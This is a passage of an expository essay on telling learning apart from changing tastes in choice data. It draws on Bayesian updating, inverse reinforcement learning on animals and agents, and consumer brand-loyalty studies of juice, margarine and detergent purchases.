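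Consumption inertia is also very easy to satisfy. Suppose 90 per cent of the students who chose jazz in the autumn choose classical in the spring. The learning model still fits if those students have learned that jazz is worth −1 to them and the other 10 per cent have learned that it is worth +19, because the average is still +1. Their choices show which kind of music they prefer but not by how much. If people also make random errors, as the Boltzmann rule assumes, some will repeat any given choice whatever has happened to their tastes.

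### When beliefs about the world change too

In these examples Nadia is uncertain only about her own enjoyment. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) allows beliefs about the outside world to change at the same time as tastes. One example is a university student who is learning which careers she would like while revising her chances of entering each. After a certain year she has nothing left to learn about what she wants, but her grades and internships keep changing her expectations, so her choice of courses may still change.

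Duraj's analyst observes outcomes as well as choices, and can therefore check people's beliefs against what happens. Suppose an employer hires applicants from one group more often than from another, although records show that both groups succeed at the job half the time. The employer may underestimate the second group's chances of success, or may prefer employees from the first group regardless of results. Duraj shows that the analyst can recover the employer's beliefs, including mistaken ones, given choices from enough different menus. The analyst can also tell when someone's taste has settled and which of two people is learning her taste faster.

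These results still require that people update by Bayes' rule within their own view of the world, that they never see an event they had thought impossible, and that their information doesn't depend on the menu. Even with records of outcomes, data from a single period don't distinguish learning about a fixed taste from a changing taste.

### Mistaken priors and imperfect learners

The martingale condition holds for averages that the agent calculates from her own beliefs. An analyst who averages over real people must assume that those beliefs are right. Suppose every student gives jazz a 50 per cent chance of being worth +2, but 80 per cent of them would enjoy it. After one session, 65 per cent have a good impression, and average expected utility rises from 0 to 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.3. With enough sessions it approaches 1.2. The average rises as it might if a fashion had taken hold, although nobody's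 taste has changed and everyone has updated correctly.

People with accurate priors can also shift together if they get the same news. A thousand savers who read one encouraging report about fund B will all move towards it. The average stays constant across all the reports that might have appeared, but only one did. The analyst therefore needs many separate pieces of news, not just many people.

The choice between term plans avoids the problem of mistaken priors because it depends only on what the student expects. If she underestimates how much she'll like jazz, she is likely to be pleasantly surprised, but she can't plan on that. The test fails, however, when a student doesn't foresee that her taste is about to drift, because she will sign up for jazz twice just as a learner would. Frick and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that people correctly anticipate how their tastes may change.

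Real people also don't follow Bayes' rule closely. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If Nadia's expected utility jumps to +1.6 after one good session, instead of the +1 that Bayes' rule gives, the analyst can predict that it will fall on average after the next one, even though she is learning about a fixed taste.

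Forecasts give some evidence of the size of such errors. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, and found 20 per cent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error in reporting a belief also adds movement, but they calculate that it would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. In a betting market for sports events, movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. An analyst who found a similar excess in people's estimates of their own enjoyment would therefore have little reason to attribute it to changing tastes.

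Some errors look even more like drift. People often give too little weight to what they believed before the latest evidence. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) model this error in *Base-Rate Neglect* and find that beliefs can follow the most recent signals and never settle. In an extreme case, Nadia judges jazz only by her last session. If she truly likes it, her estimate is +1 after three sessions in four and −1 after the rest. It changes sign 37.5 per cent of the time, so the expected squared change is 1.5 at every session after the first. By the fourth session, her expected total of squared changes has passed the Bayesian limit of 4, and it keeps growing at a steady rate, as it would for a random-walk taste. Over a long record the two still differ, because Nadia's estimates keep returning to the same two values, while a random walk tends to wander further from where it started.

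Someone whose beliefs break the condition can still learn the truth. *Divisible Updating* describes a class of learners whose beliefs are not a martingale but whose *shadow beliefs*, a transformed version of those beliefs, are. If the transformation is continuous and leaves certainties unchanged, these learners still arrive at the truth when it is among the possibilities they consider. An analyst who treated every violation as a change of taste would mistake their unusual way of learning for drift.

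### When choosing changes the taste

So far we have assumed that tastes change independently of what people choose. But playing jazz might make Nadia like it more. Economists call it state dependence when a past choice directly alters later ones, and they look for it in shopping records, among other places. Even without state dependence, past choices help predict later ones because they reveal tastes that tend to last.

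Frick and colleagues derive a test for one way past options can have a lasting influence on tastes. Suppose a school adds folk music to a first-term choice between jazz and classical, and the share of students who choose jazz stays the same. The folk players must then have come from among those who would have chosen classical, and the jazz players are the same kind of people as before. In the second term, they should make the same choices as jazz players at an otherwise identical school that never offered folk. If they don't, perhaps because seeing folk on the list made them more curious about it, no model in which tastes evolve independently of menus and choices can explain the data.

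Some students play jazz partly to find out whether they like it, and they decide to play before they know how the session will go. If their priors are accurate and playing only informs them, the martingale condition implies that their average expected utility is the same after the session as before. If playing also creates a liking for jazz, the average rises. The average has to include the students who give up afterwards, because those who continue are mostly the ones with good impressions.

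*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) studies a more elaborate kind of feedback. An observer infers the likely distribution of people's hidden preferences from public behaviour, and this inferred distribution then influences what people want and how their wants change. In the paper's example, investors choosing between a safe asset and a risky one watch how others trade and infer the mood of the market. The inferred mood affects their own preferences, and so the next round of trading.

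Pramanik proves that a model in which tastes evolve independently of behaviour can reproduce the full data if and only if such feedback has no effect on choices. The proof requires the menus to be varied enough that choices from at least one menu change whenever the feedback changes how some people rank the options, and that any two different distributions of preferences produce different choices from at least one menu. Under a further assumption of this sort, the data determine how people rank the options in each situation and how the distribution of preferences develops, but not the underlying equations, because different equations can lead to the same rankings and development.

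The full data include how investors with one distribution of preferences would choose if the inferred distribution were different, which no one could observe by watching a market. In Pramanik's equilibrium the two distributions always coincide, so someone would have to intervene to separate them, perhaps by giving investors a misleading report of the distribution. The theorem also covers only feedback that passes through the inferred distribution. Pramanik's classification groups tastes that respond directly to a person's past choices with tastes that evolve independently, so the result does not help to identify a pianist who grows fond of jazz by playing it.

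## Fitting a learning model and a drift model to the same behaviour

Most of the tests so far need a large population or an agent who can state her expectations. An analyst with a record of one agent's behaviour can instead write each explanation as a statistical model and see which predicts the record better. If beliefs and rewards can change in any way, both models will predict the record equally well, as they did for the saver, so the analyst has to specify how beliefs and rewards change.

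### Three models of one record

Write a_t for the agent's choice in session t, and P(a_t | R, K) for the probability of that choice when the agent has reward R and knowledge K. In the learning model, R stays fixed, and an update rule turns the agent's old knowledge and latest experience into new knowledge, K_{t+1}. The probability of the whole record is

P(a_1 | R, K_1) × P(a_2 | R, K_2) × … × P(a_n | R, K_n)

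In the drift model, K stays fixed and the reward moves. It may follow a random walk, R_{t+1} = R_t + ε_t, where ε_t is a random step with variance σ², or it may stay the same for long periods and occasionally jump. Nobody observes the path the reward takes, so the analyst averages over the possible paths, weighting each by its probability:

Σ P(R_1, …, R_n) × P(a_1 | R_1, K) × … × P(a_n | R_n, K)

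A third model lets both change, so each factor becomes P(a_t | R_t, K_t). All three models have settings that the analyst doesn't know, such as the agent's initial beliefs or σ. Averaging the record's probability over plausible values of these settings gives a model's *marginal likelihood*. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the factor by which the record should multiply the odds between them.

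Suppose Nadia's assistant starts to note whether each hard study comes together. She picks the hard study in three sessions and the easy one in the next three. In the learning model, an easy piece is worth 5 to her and a successful hard one 10, with β at 0.5, as before. She starts with a belief of 0.8, as if she had succeeded in four of five earlier attempts, and gives each new attempt the same weight. Three failures therefore bring her belief down to 4/8, or 0.5. In the drift model, her belief stays at 0.8, but before each session after the first there is a 10 per cent chance that her reward for success falls from 10 to 3.75, if it hasn't already. The third model combines the two. The probabilities of her six choices are:

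| | If the three hard studies failed | If they succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.042 | 0.0014 |
| Drift | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Both | 0.061 | 0.029 |

If the hard studies failed, her choices favour learning over drift by only 1.3 to 1. If they succeeded, a learner would have had no reason to give up, and the same choices favour drift by about 24 to 1. The combined model fits fairly well in either case, but six choices are too few to establish that both learning and drift occurred.

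The drift model gives the same result in both columns because it does not depend on how the sessions went. In a different drift model, failure itself could make Nadia care less about difficulty. If each failure lowered her expected reward for a hard study by as much as it does in the learning model, this model would also give the first record a probability of 0.042. The comparison can therefore show that her choices respond to outcomes, but not whether the outcomes changed what she believes or what she wants.

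The analyst should also test each model on behaviour from after the period she fitted it to. Leaving out sessions scattered through the record is too easy a test, because a drift model can fill each gap from the sessions on either side. Forecasting next month is harder. Under a random walk, the best forecast of Nadia's reward next month is her current reward. The learning model predicts that she will turn further away from hard studies if she keeps failing at them, and return to them if she starts to succeed.

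### Inferring the reward of a learner

Giles and Chan simulated what happens when an analyst is right or wrong about whether an agent is learning. Their stationary demonstrator already knew its environment and chose by the Boltzmann rule. Their learners also used the Boltzmann rule, but with a table of estimated values that began at zero and changed after each attempt. One learner, using *Q-learning*, moved each estimate towards the reward it had just received plus the estimated value of the place it had reached. A second, using *direct evaluation*, moved each estimate towards the total reward that followed. A third blended the two methods in a proportion set by λ.

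One program for inferring a learner's reward kept a copy of the learner for each candidate reward. It calculated how probable each demonstration was for each copy, then let each copy learn from that demonstration as if it had received its own candidate reward. This amounts to calculating the learning model's likelihood once for each candidate.

Their main test used the grid with 25 candidate rewards described earlier. The grid had one hole and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4, and moves sometimes went sideways at random. Over 150 runs, the program barely improved on its initial guess when it modelled a Q-learner as stationary. It did about as badly when it modelled a stationary demonstrator as a learner, because that model predicts clumsy early attempts, so the program misinterpreted competent ones.

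Mistakes about the details of the learning rule mattered less. When the demonstrator's λ was 0.5, the program still assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8.

Giles and Chan also found that a learner can reveal more than an expert. In one example, an agent presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana. If each button gives each fruit half the time, an agent who knows this has no reason to prefer a button, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. A learner who gets a banana and then presses the same button again probably likes bananas. In another test, they used potential shaping to construct four rewards that produced identical expert behaviour, so the program could not tell them apart by watching an expert. After watching a fairly reliable learner 500 times, it identified the right one with near certainty.

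These experiments did not include reward drift, either as the cause of a demonstrator's behaviour or as a rival explanation. So they show that an analyst should not ignore learning, but not that she could distinguish it from a change in reward.

More recent theory also keeps the reward fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) examine what an observer can infer under two descriptions of a learner. The weaker description is only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action eventually vanishes. The observer can then discover the learner's preferred action but not how much it values the others. For example, a learner that always takes the first action may value only that action or value all of them equally.

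Under the stronger description, the learner follows the Boltzmann rule and its reward estimates approach the truth. It keeps taking inferior actions at rates that depend on their value, so the observer can infer the relative value of each action from how often the learner takes it. If Nadia settles into choosing hard studies 27 per cent of the time and β is 0.5, the value of a hard study minus that of an easy piece is log(0.27/0.73)/0.5, or about −2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough. This works because later choices eventually outweigh the early mistakes. If the reward had drifted, the same calculation would mix the learner's old preferences with its new ones.

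### How a drift model absorbs learning

An unrestricted drift model can explain any record, because the analyst can pick a reward for each of Nadia's six sessions that is extreme enough to make her actual choice almost certain. The record then has a probability close to 1, whatever happened with the hard studies. If the analyst compares only the best-fitting version of each model, the drift model will always fit better.

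Marginal likelihood removes this advantage because it averages over all the paths, including those that fit badly. Suppose Nadia's reward is drawn anew each session and is as likely to favour one piece by a given amount as the other. Each choice then has a probability of one half, and the record has a probability of 1/64, or 0.016. That is lower than the learning model's 0.042 if she failed, but higher than its 0.0014 if she succeeded.

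Averaging over paths doesn't help if the comparison includes no learning model. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) describes an animal's reward as a weighted sum of a few maps, each giving the value of every place in a maze. The weights follow random walks. In thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth, Ashwood and colleagues found a "water" map that dominated when a mouse entered and a "home" map that took over after about six seconds. Their model predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

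The fixed-reward methods also assumed that the mice had nothing to learn, so the methods' poor performance is not evidence against learning. Learning is still an unlikely explanation, because the shift from water to home recurred within trips, and when Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips for analysis, they happened to exclude roughly the first 25 by each mouse. Thirst and tiredness are more plausible causes, and an analyst could treat both as part of the situation.

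A second group of mice had free access to water and no water port in the maze. For these mice, the method found an "explore" map, which gave value to many places in the maze and very little to home. Its weight was positive early in a trip. A mouse that entered to find out what was there and left after looking around might behave in much the same way. Because the model assumes that the mouse already knows the maze, it can represent curiosity only as a liking for places.

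### Limits on the speed and number of changes

Limiting how fast the reward can drift is one way to make the comparison between the two models informative again. After n steps, a random walk whose steps have standard deviation σ has typically moved by about σ√n. Suppose the hard study's advantage for Nadia falls from +3 to −2 over 100 sessions. If σ is 0.5, the typical movement is 5, so this fall is unremarkable. If σ is 0.1, the typical movement is 1, and the chance of a fall of 5 or more is less than one in a million.

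The answer therefore depends heavily on σ, so the analyst needs a good reason for her choice. Ashwood and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best predicted held-out trips. If the agent was learning, that procedure could yield a σ large enough for the drift model to fit changes caused by learning. It would be safer to estimate σ from choices the agent made when it had little left to learn, such as Nadia's choices among pieces she has played for years.

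Another way is to limit the number of changes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that provably finds the fewest reward switches that can explain the behaviour. It works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts a new interval. In tests on simulated agents whose reward switched five times in 50 steps, it found all five switches with eight million demonstrations, but only about one on average with 200,000. It never found too many, so a low count may mean that the analyst has too little data.

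As in the saver's case, a limit on switches helps most when behaviour changes gradually. Suppose the analyst gives a switch a probability of 1 per cent at each step. If a drift model needs twenty switches to follow a slow improvement, its prior probability is tiny, and a learning rule that predicts the same improvement will be far more probable. If behaviour changes in one sudden step, the drift model needs only one switch, which lowers its prior probability by a factor of about a hundred. The analyst would then need to know what the agent experienced just before the change.

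Researchers have compared different kinds of drift. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* reports that sudden steps describe animals' changes of intention better than smooth variation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) let an animal's past decisions and surroundings influence its policy and rewards, and their model outperformed versions without these influences. A learner's choices also depend on its history, so some of the improvement may have come from learning.

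Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses how well an observer can track a reward that jumps while the agent is still learning. The observer's program revises its estimate in steps of a fixed size. If the reward jumps much less often than the program adjusts, the reward is practically constant during estimation. If the jumps and adjustments happen at a similar pace, the program tracks the jumps. If the reward jumps much more often, the program recovers only an average of the different rewards, weighted by how often each occurs. A person whose wants alternated daily could therefore seem to have one stable, moderate preference if the observer's estimate took months to adjust.

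Krishnamurthy can distinguish learning from jumps because the observer receives noisy *gradients*, which show how the agent's behaviour would have to change to raise its current reward. Ordinary choice data don't include this information. Nadia's log, for example, records which piece she picked but not which change would please her more.

### Mice learning a task from scratch

*Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* (Geadah and Pillow, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two models. The study covered 31 mice learning to turn a wheel to centre a striped pattern that appeared on the left or the right. The mice earned sugar water for correct turns and trained for a median of 22 days.

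Geadah and Pillow predict each turn from five things: a constant bias, the contrast of the pattern on each side, the previous choice and the previous correct side. The weights w on these inputs change after every trial:

w_{t+1} = w_t + α × (change predicted by the learning rule) + random step

Here α is the learning rate. Setting it to zero gives pure drift, and removing the random step gives pure learning. The weights can't be observed directly, so Geadah and Pillow estimated the marginal likelihood by simulating many possible paths for them. A model with both terms did better than drift alone. In its best version, each weight had its own learning rate, and the fitted rates showed that mice tended to learn one side before the other. The mice also tended to get worse after a mistake, whereas under the standard rule they would learn only from correct turns.

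The share of change that looks like learning depends on which learning rule the analyst fits. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* reports that a standard rule explained only 30 per cent of the changes in mice on the same task. Adding parameters for a baseline against which the animal judges each reward raised the share to 92 per cent. An analyst who stopped at the standard rule would have attributed most of the mice's learning to random drift. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) replaces the formula with a neural network, which predicts held-out data better. In the rules it infers, rewards from several trials back affect what a mouse learns.

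In these models, though, the policy drifts while the reward stays fixed. Geadah and Pillow treat a drop of sugar water as worth the same throughout. The random steps could reflect a change in what the mouse wants, inattention, or a flaw in the learning rule. In one version, they let the learning rate follow a random walk and found that it varied considerably during training. But in the simplest form of their rule, the learning rate multiplies the reward, so a mouse that had come to want the water twice as much would change its weights exactly as if it were learning twice as fast.

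### When neither model is true

Real agents follow none of these models exactly. As data accumulate, marginal likelihood favours whichever model predicts better on average, even if both are poor. If one model gives each choice a probability 1 per cent higher than the other does, the odds in its favour after 1,000 choices are about 21,000 to 1. These odds measure how much better one model predicts the choices than the other, not how likely it is that the agent learned.

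An analyst can learn more from the comparison by trying several learning rules and several kinds of drift. If every reasonable learning rule outperforms every reasonable drift model, the conclusion depends less on the details of any one model. If the better model changes with the choice of learning rule, as it might have for the mice, she should leave the question open. She can also simulate records from the better model and check that they resemble the real one on features she didn't use to fit it, such as how often the agent gives up after a failure.

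Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is a further test. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* infers time-varying rewards in an open grid, then uses them to predict behaviour after walls or sticky squares are added. Its method based on a few features predicted behaviour almost as well as the true reward did. The random-walk method of Ashwood and colleagues, which had fewer demonstrations, did better than a fixed reward in the sticky grid but worse in the one with walls.

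## Habit, learning and stable differences in shopping data

For decades, market-research firms have recorded what households buy at supermarkets. Unlike Nadia's log, these records include changes that the households didn't cause, such as shops cutting prices and raising them again. An analyst can therefore see what a household buys after a discount has led it to switch from its usual brand. The records also cover thousands of households, and lasting differences between them can look just like the effects of past purchases.

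### Repeat purchases without memory

Suppose a shop sells two brands of coffee, A and B. Half of its customers choose A 90 per cent of the time, and the other half choose it 10 per cent of the time. Each purchase is independent of the one before, so nobody is learning or forming a habit. Customers who favour A make 90 per cent of all purchases of A, and the rest make 10 per cent. The chance that someone who has just bought A will buy it again next time is therefore

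0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Someone who has just bought B has only an 18 per cent chance of buying A next. An analyst who pooled the customers might easily conclude that buying A makes people want it again.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls state dependence *spurious* when past behavior helps predict later behavior but doesn't affect it. This comes from *unobserved heterogeneity*, meaning stable differences between people that the analyst doesn't measure. State dependence is *true* if a person would have behaved differently later without the earlier experience. Heckman illustrates this with people drawing balls from urns. If each person's urn has a different mixture of red and black balls and they always put the ball back, past draws help predict later ones but don't affect them. If drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, past draws do affect later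 ones. Heckman also considers urns whose contents change at random, whatever the person draws. Recent draws then predict later ones better than old draws do, although no draw affects another. A taste that drifts for reasons unrelated to purchases would produce the same pattern.

Longer histories can help tell these cases apart. Imagine another coffee shop where all customers are alike and have an 82 per cent chance of buying the same brand as last time. Successive pairs of purchases look the same in both shops. But among customers who bought B and then A, 82 per cent will choose A next in the second shop, compared with half in the first, where either kind of customer is equally likely to have made those two purchases.

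Heckman applied the distinction to married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, past work made a woman more likely to work now, even after he allowed for differences of a very general kind between women. Methods that handled those differences badly gave estimates of the effect that were much too large.

Heckman's definition of true state dependence covers any experience that alters later preferences, prices or constraints. A woman might stay in work because experience has made her better at the job and raised her wage, or because she has come to enjoy it. Similarly, an analyst who finds that past purchases affect later ones still has to ask whether they changed what the buyer knows or what she wants.

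Stable differences account for most of the persistence in shopping data. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand* (Keane, 2013) describes an earlier analysis of ketchup purchases by 1,150 consumers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. When the model left out differences in taste, having bought a brand before seemed to raise its appeal by as much as a 22.5 per cent price cut. When the model included seven kinds of variation in taste, some of which changed over time, the effect shrank to that of a 4 per cent price cut.

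### Loyalty to orange juice and margarine

In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) investigated what inertia remains after accounting for such differences. They used the research firm AC Nielsen's records of purchases in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. They studied 355 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 429 that bought tub margarine, with an average of nine or ten purchases per household.

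The raw figures resemble those from the coffee shop. Minute Maid accounted for 43 per cent of purchases of the juices studied, but households that had last bought it at a discount chose it again 74 per cent of the time. Many of those households probably preferred Minute Maid anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show that buying it affected their later choices.

In their model, a household's utility from brand j is

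u_j = α_j + ηp_j + γ·[1 if j was the last brand bought] + a random term

Here α_j is the household's lasting taste for the brand, p_j is the price and η, normally negative, is the household's response to price. The coefficient γ measures *inertia*, the extra utility from buying the same brand again. Each household has its own values of α, η and γ.

Earlier researchers usually assumed that these values follow a bell curve across households. If some households love a brand and others are indifferent to it, a single bell curve fits badly, and γ may reflect taste differences that the curve misses. Dubé and colleagues instead used a mixture of five bell curves. The estimated taste for Shedd's margarine had two peaks, one among households that strongly preferred it and one among households that saw it as similar to other brands. Using ten curves brought no further improvement.

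They compared models by log marginal likelihood. A gain of one point multiplies the odds in favour of a model by about 2.7. Compared with a five-curve model without inertia, the gains were:

| Addition to the model | Margarine | Orange juice |
|---|---|---|
| Last brand bought | +24 | +94 |
| Last brand bought, with shopping trips in random order | −6 | +25 |
| Prices at the last purchase, without the last brand | +58 | +139 |

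Dubé and colleagues print two values for the margarine model with the last brand included. The gain of 24 is based on the value that agrees with their other results; the other value would give a gain of 74.

The random ordering tests whether γ merely reflects stable tastes. Shuffling each customer's purchases in the first coffee shop would leave the repeat rate at 82 per cent. If the households' inertia also came only from stable tastes, the model should have fitted the shuffled trips just as well as the real ones. For margarine, the gain in fit from the inertia term disappeared after shuffling, but for orange juice about a quarter of it remained. Dubé and colleagues treat the fit to the shuffled trips as roughly equal to the fit without an inertia term, but some of the apparent inertia in orange juice may still come from taste differences that the five curves missed.

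The order of purchases also matters if tastes change on their own. A household that loses its taste for sweet drinks for a month may buy the same sharp juice several times, even though no purchase affects the next. Researchers can test for this using past prices. A low price for Minute Maid last month does not affect a taste that changes on its own, but it may have led the household to buy Minute Maid, and so to favour it now. In both categories, adding past prices improved the fit substantially.

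However, past prices improved the fit by more than the last brand did, so they probably matter in other ways too. Keane suggests that shoppers may judge today's price against what they remember paying, use past prices to guess when the next sale will come, or take a history of high prices as a sign of quality. Each of these would make past prices useful for predicting choices even if past purchases had no effect.

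Dubé and colleagues' test using discounts is more convincing. If tastes merely wander, a household that bought a brand only because it was discounted should return to its usual brand when the price rises, because its tastes haven't changed. If buying a brand itself affects later choices, the household should tend to stay with the new one. For orange juice, the estimated inertia was almost the same after a discounted purchase as after one at the normal price, and for margarine it was slightly lower after a discount. Neither stable nor wandering tastes would easily produce this result.

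### How a Bayesian shopper learns

A household that tries a brand at a discount and stays with it may have come to like the brand more, or may have learned how good it is. Economists usually model this learning with a Bayesian shopper who is uncertain about quality and dislikes uncertainty.

Suppose a shopper knows her usual detergent well, and it is worth 5 to her. She expects a new one to have a quality of 5 too, but with a variance of 1. If she values a detergent at its expected quality minus the variance, the new one is worth only 4 to her, and she won't buy it at the same price. Then she tries it because it is discounted. As in the bell-curve example of Nadia's jazz sessions, the first bottle halves her variance, and her new estimate is halfway between the quality she expected and the quality she experienced.

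If the bottle was exactly as good as she expected, the detergent is now worth 4.5 to her. She is more likely to buy it, although she likes clean clothes as much as before and hasn't raised her estimate of how well it works. If her reading was 7, her estimate rises to 6 and the detergent is worth 5.5, so she may keep buying it at full price.

The effect fades with experience. If the second and third bottles also perform as expected, they add only 0.17 and 0.08 to the detergent's value. Once she knows a brand well, another bottle barely affects her choices. But in Dubé and colleagues' loyalty model, buying a brand adds the same γ to its utility next time, whether the household has bought it once or a hundred times. Inertia that fades with experience of a brand therefore suggests learning, while stable inertia suggests that purchases change utility.

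Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane fitted a model of this sort in 1996, and Keane's survey describes it in detail. They studied 167 households in Sioux Falls that bought liquid detergent over 51 weeks. Meters on the households' televisions recorded which advertisements they saw. Three of the seven brands came onto the market during the study, so the households had new brands to learn about. In the model, advertisements and use both give households noisy information about a brand's quality.

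They estimated that a household's initial beliefs about a brand had a variance of 0.053, and that the error in one experience of using it had a standard deviation of 0.374. The first purchase therefore removes about 27 per cent of the initial variance, and the tenth removes less than 2 per cent. The error in one advertisement had a standard deviation of 3.418, so one purchase is about as informative as 84 advertisements.

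Erdem and Keane compared the learning model with a loyalty model in the style of Guadagni and Little, who gave each brand a score based on a household's past purchases, with recent ones counting most. The learning model fitted much better, with a log likelihood of −7,312 against −7,463. But Guadagni and Little's original model did not allow for stable differences in taste. In a learning model, households that begin alike come to value brands differently because some have better experiences than others. Part of its better fit may therefore have come from allowing households to differ at all.

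Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, credit two decades of such models with a better understanding of brand loyalty. In his own survey that year, Keane is more cautious about its cause. He finds broad agreement that past purchases affect later ones and that differences in taste matter more, but little agreement on whether the effect comes from learning, habit or goods stored at home.

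### Whether the juice buyers were learning

Supermarkets don't offer the advance commitments that the axioms of Frick and colleagues require, so Dubé and colleagues looked for other signs that knowledge caused the inertia. They first considered search. Shoppers often know little about the other products on the shelf. In one study they cite, people chose a product an average of 13 seconds after entering the aisle, and only 11 per cent examined more than one. A shopper might buy the same juice every week only because she knows where it is.

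A display in the aisle makes a brand easier to find. If shoppers kept buying the same brand because others were hard to find, a display for a rival brand should have weakened this inertia. Displays did make people more likely to buy the brand on show, but the estimated inertia was nearly the same with and without a display for a rival. Difficulty in finding other brands therefore does not seem to have caused it.

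To test for learning, Dubé and colleagues first compared households by the age of the main shopper. They assumed that shoppers over 35 had more experience and should show less inertia if learning caused it. They found no clear difference, but the estimates were imprecise. For orange juice, the difference in γ could have been between −1.9 and 1.75. Age is also a crude measure of how well someone knows a brand of juice.

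A better test uses E, each household's running total of purchases of a brand. Dubé and colleagues replaced the constant γ with γ₁ + γ₂E and also let E affect utility directly. If inertia came from learning, γ₂ should be negative, because a household learns less from each purchase of a brand it already knows. But the estimated distribution of γ₂ was centred on zero in both categories. Letting inertia vary with experience worsened the fit for orange juice and improved it for margarine, by 6 points according to the paper's text and 36 according to its table.

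Letting E affect utility directly, without changing γ, improved the fit by about 249 points for margarine and 170 for orange juice. Dubé and colleagues caution that E brings new information into the model, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others. The fit may have improved because a running total reflects which brands a household has always liked. But Erdem and Keane's model also predicts that the total number of purchases matters more than which brand was bought last, so a test that looks for learning only in the effect of the last brand could miss it.

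Other kinds of learners would not show fading inertia either. A household that gradually forgets what each margarine is like will usually be most certain about the one it bought last. This gives it a reason to buy that one again, however many tubs it has had before, so its inertia would look like Dubé and colleagues' γ.

Households probably also had little left to learn, since these brands had been on sale for years and most households would have known them before the recording began. Inertia is much more likely to fade when products are new. The published version, *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010), reaches the same conclusion as the working paper. According to its abstract, the data fit a form of loyalty in which past purchases or consumption change preferences, but do not fit search or learning. The evidence supports this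 conclusion for familiar juices and margarines, and for learners who do not forget what they have learned.

It is less clear that these households came to want something new. Dubé and colleagues note that their model also describes people who incur a psychological cost whenever they switch brands. For the median household, this cost would equal 28 per cent of the average price of margarine and 21 per cent of the average price of orange juice. A household that dislikes switching could have the same tastes all along. Its reward would then never change, and the last brand it bought would be part of its situation, like the length of Nadia's evenings. A blind tasting might help distinguish the two explanations, since someone who only dislikes switching should enjoy the juice no more than before, but shopping data record only purchases.

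### New products and different initial beliefs

Researchers have found more evidence of learning where people had more to learn. Daniel Ackerberg compared how advertising for a newly launched yogurt affected households that had already bought it and households that hadn't. Advertising that gives information should matter less to people who have eaten the yogurt, while advertising that makes the yogurt more prestigious should affect both groups. The advertising mainly affected households that hadn't bought the yogurt before. Dubé and colleagues count Ackerberg's work as substantial evidence of learning about new products. They also cite research that attributes persistence in television viewing to learning, since new programmes appear all the time.

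Even with a new product, an analyst has to decide what buyers believed at the start. Consider two households that never buy the supermarket's own-brand coffee. One has tried it and dislikes it, while the other would enjoy it but wrongly expects it to be bad. If their expected utilities are the same, the Boltzmann rule gives them the same probability of buying it. The mistaken household would correct its belief if it tried the coffee, but it never buys any, so its mistake can last as long as the other household's dislike. Their purchase records will look the same throughout. A free bag could reveal the difference, because the mistaken household would discover that it likes the coffee and might start buying it.

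Analysts who ignore stable differences in taste between households can find learning where there is none. Suppose a model gives every household the same tastes and the same initial beliefs about two brands, but in the data some households buy one brand nearly every time from the first week, while others buy its rival. The model can explain this only if the households had very different experiences early on and learned quickly from them. The analyst would then mistake a lasting difference in taste for rapid early learning.

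Shin, Misra and Horsky addressed this problem in *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* (2012) by combining a survey with till records for the same consumers. The survey asked what people thought of the brands, so the model no longer had to infer every initial difference from later purchases. The stated beliefs predicted choices well. Without them, the model "vastly overstated" how much people were learning about packaged goods and gave different estimates of who was learning what.

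Survey answers can correct estimates of loyalty too. In *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, which also combines a survey with till records, the standard model underestimated the importance of brand preferences and overestimated loyalty.

These surveys capture lasting differences between people well, but a high rating for a coffee may reflect either a belief about its quality or a taste for strong coffee. To separate the two, an interviewer would have to ask both how strong the shopper thinks the coffee is and how strong she likes it. Also, if choosing a brand makes people rate it more highly, as some psychologists have argued from laboratory experiments, a survey taken after years of purchases will record some of the effects of habit as original tastes.

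### Purchases before the record begins

Till records normally begin long after a household started shopping. The analyst doesn't know which brand the household bought just before the first recorded week, but households that like brand A are more likely to have bought it. Economists call this the *initial-conditions problem*.

*State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) examines two common shortcuts for setting a household's starting loyalty. Some researchers infer it from the first recorded purchase and treat it as unrelated to the household's tastes. If the household then keeps buying A because it likes A, the model attributes some of this persistence to inertia and so overestimates inertia. Other researchers assume that every household starts with no loyalty. Their models attribute too much of the persistence to taste, which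 makes the estimate of inertia too low.

Simonov and colleagues report biases of up to a factor of 2 to 2.5 that shrink only slowly as the purchase record gets longer. Controlling for differences in taste does not remove these biases, because the missing information is how those tastes affected earlier purchases.

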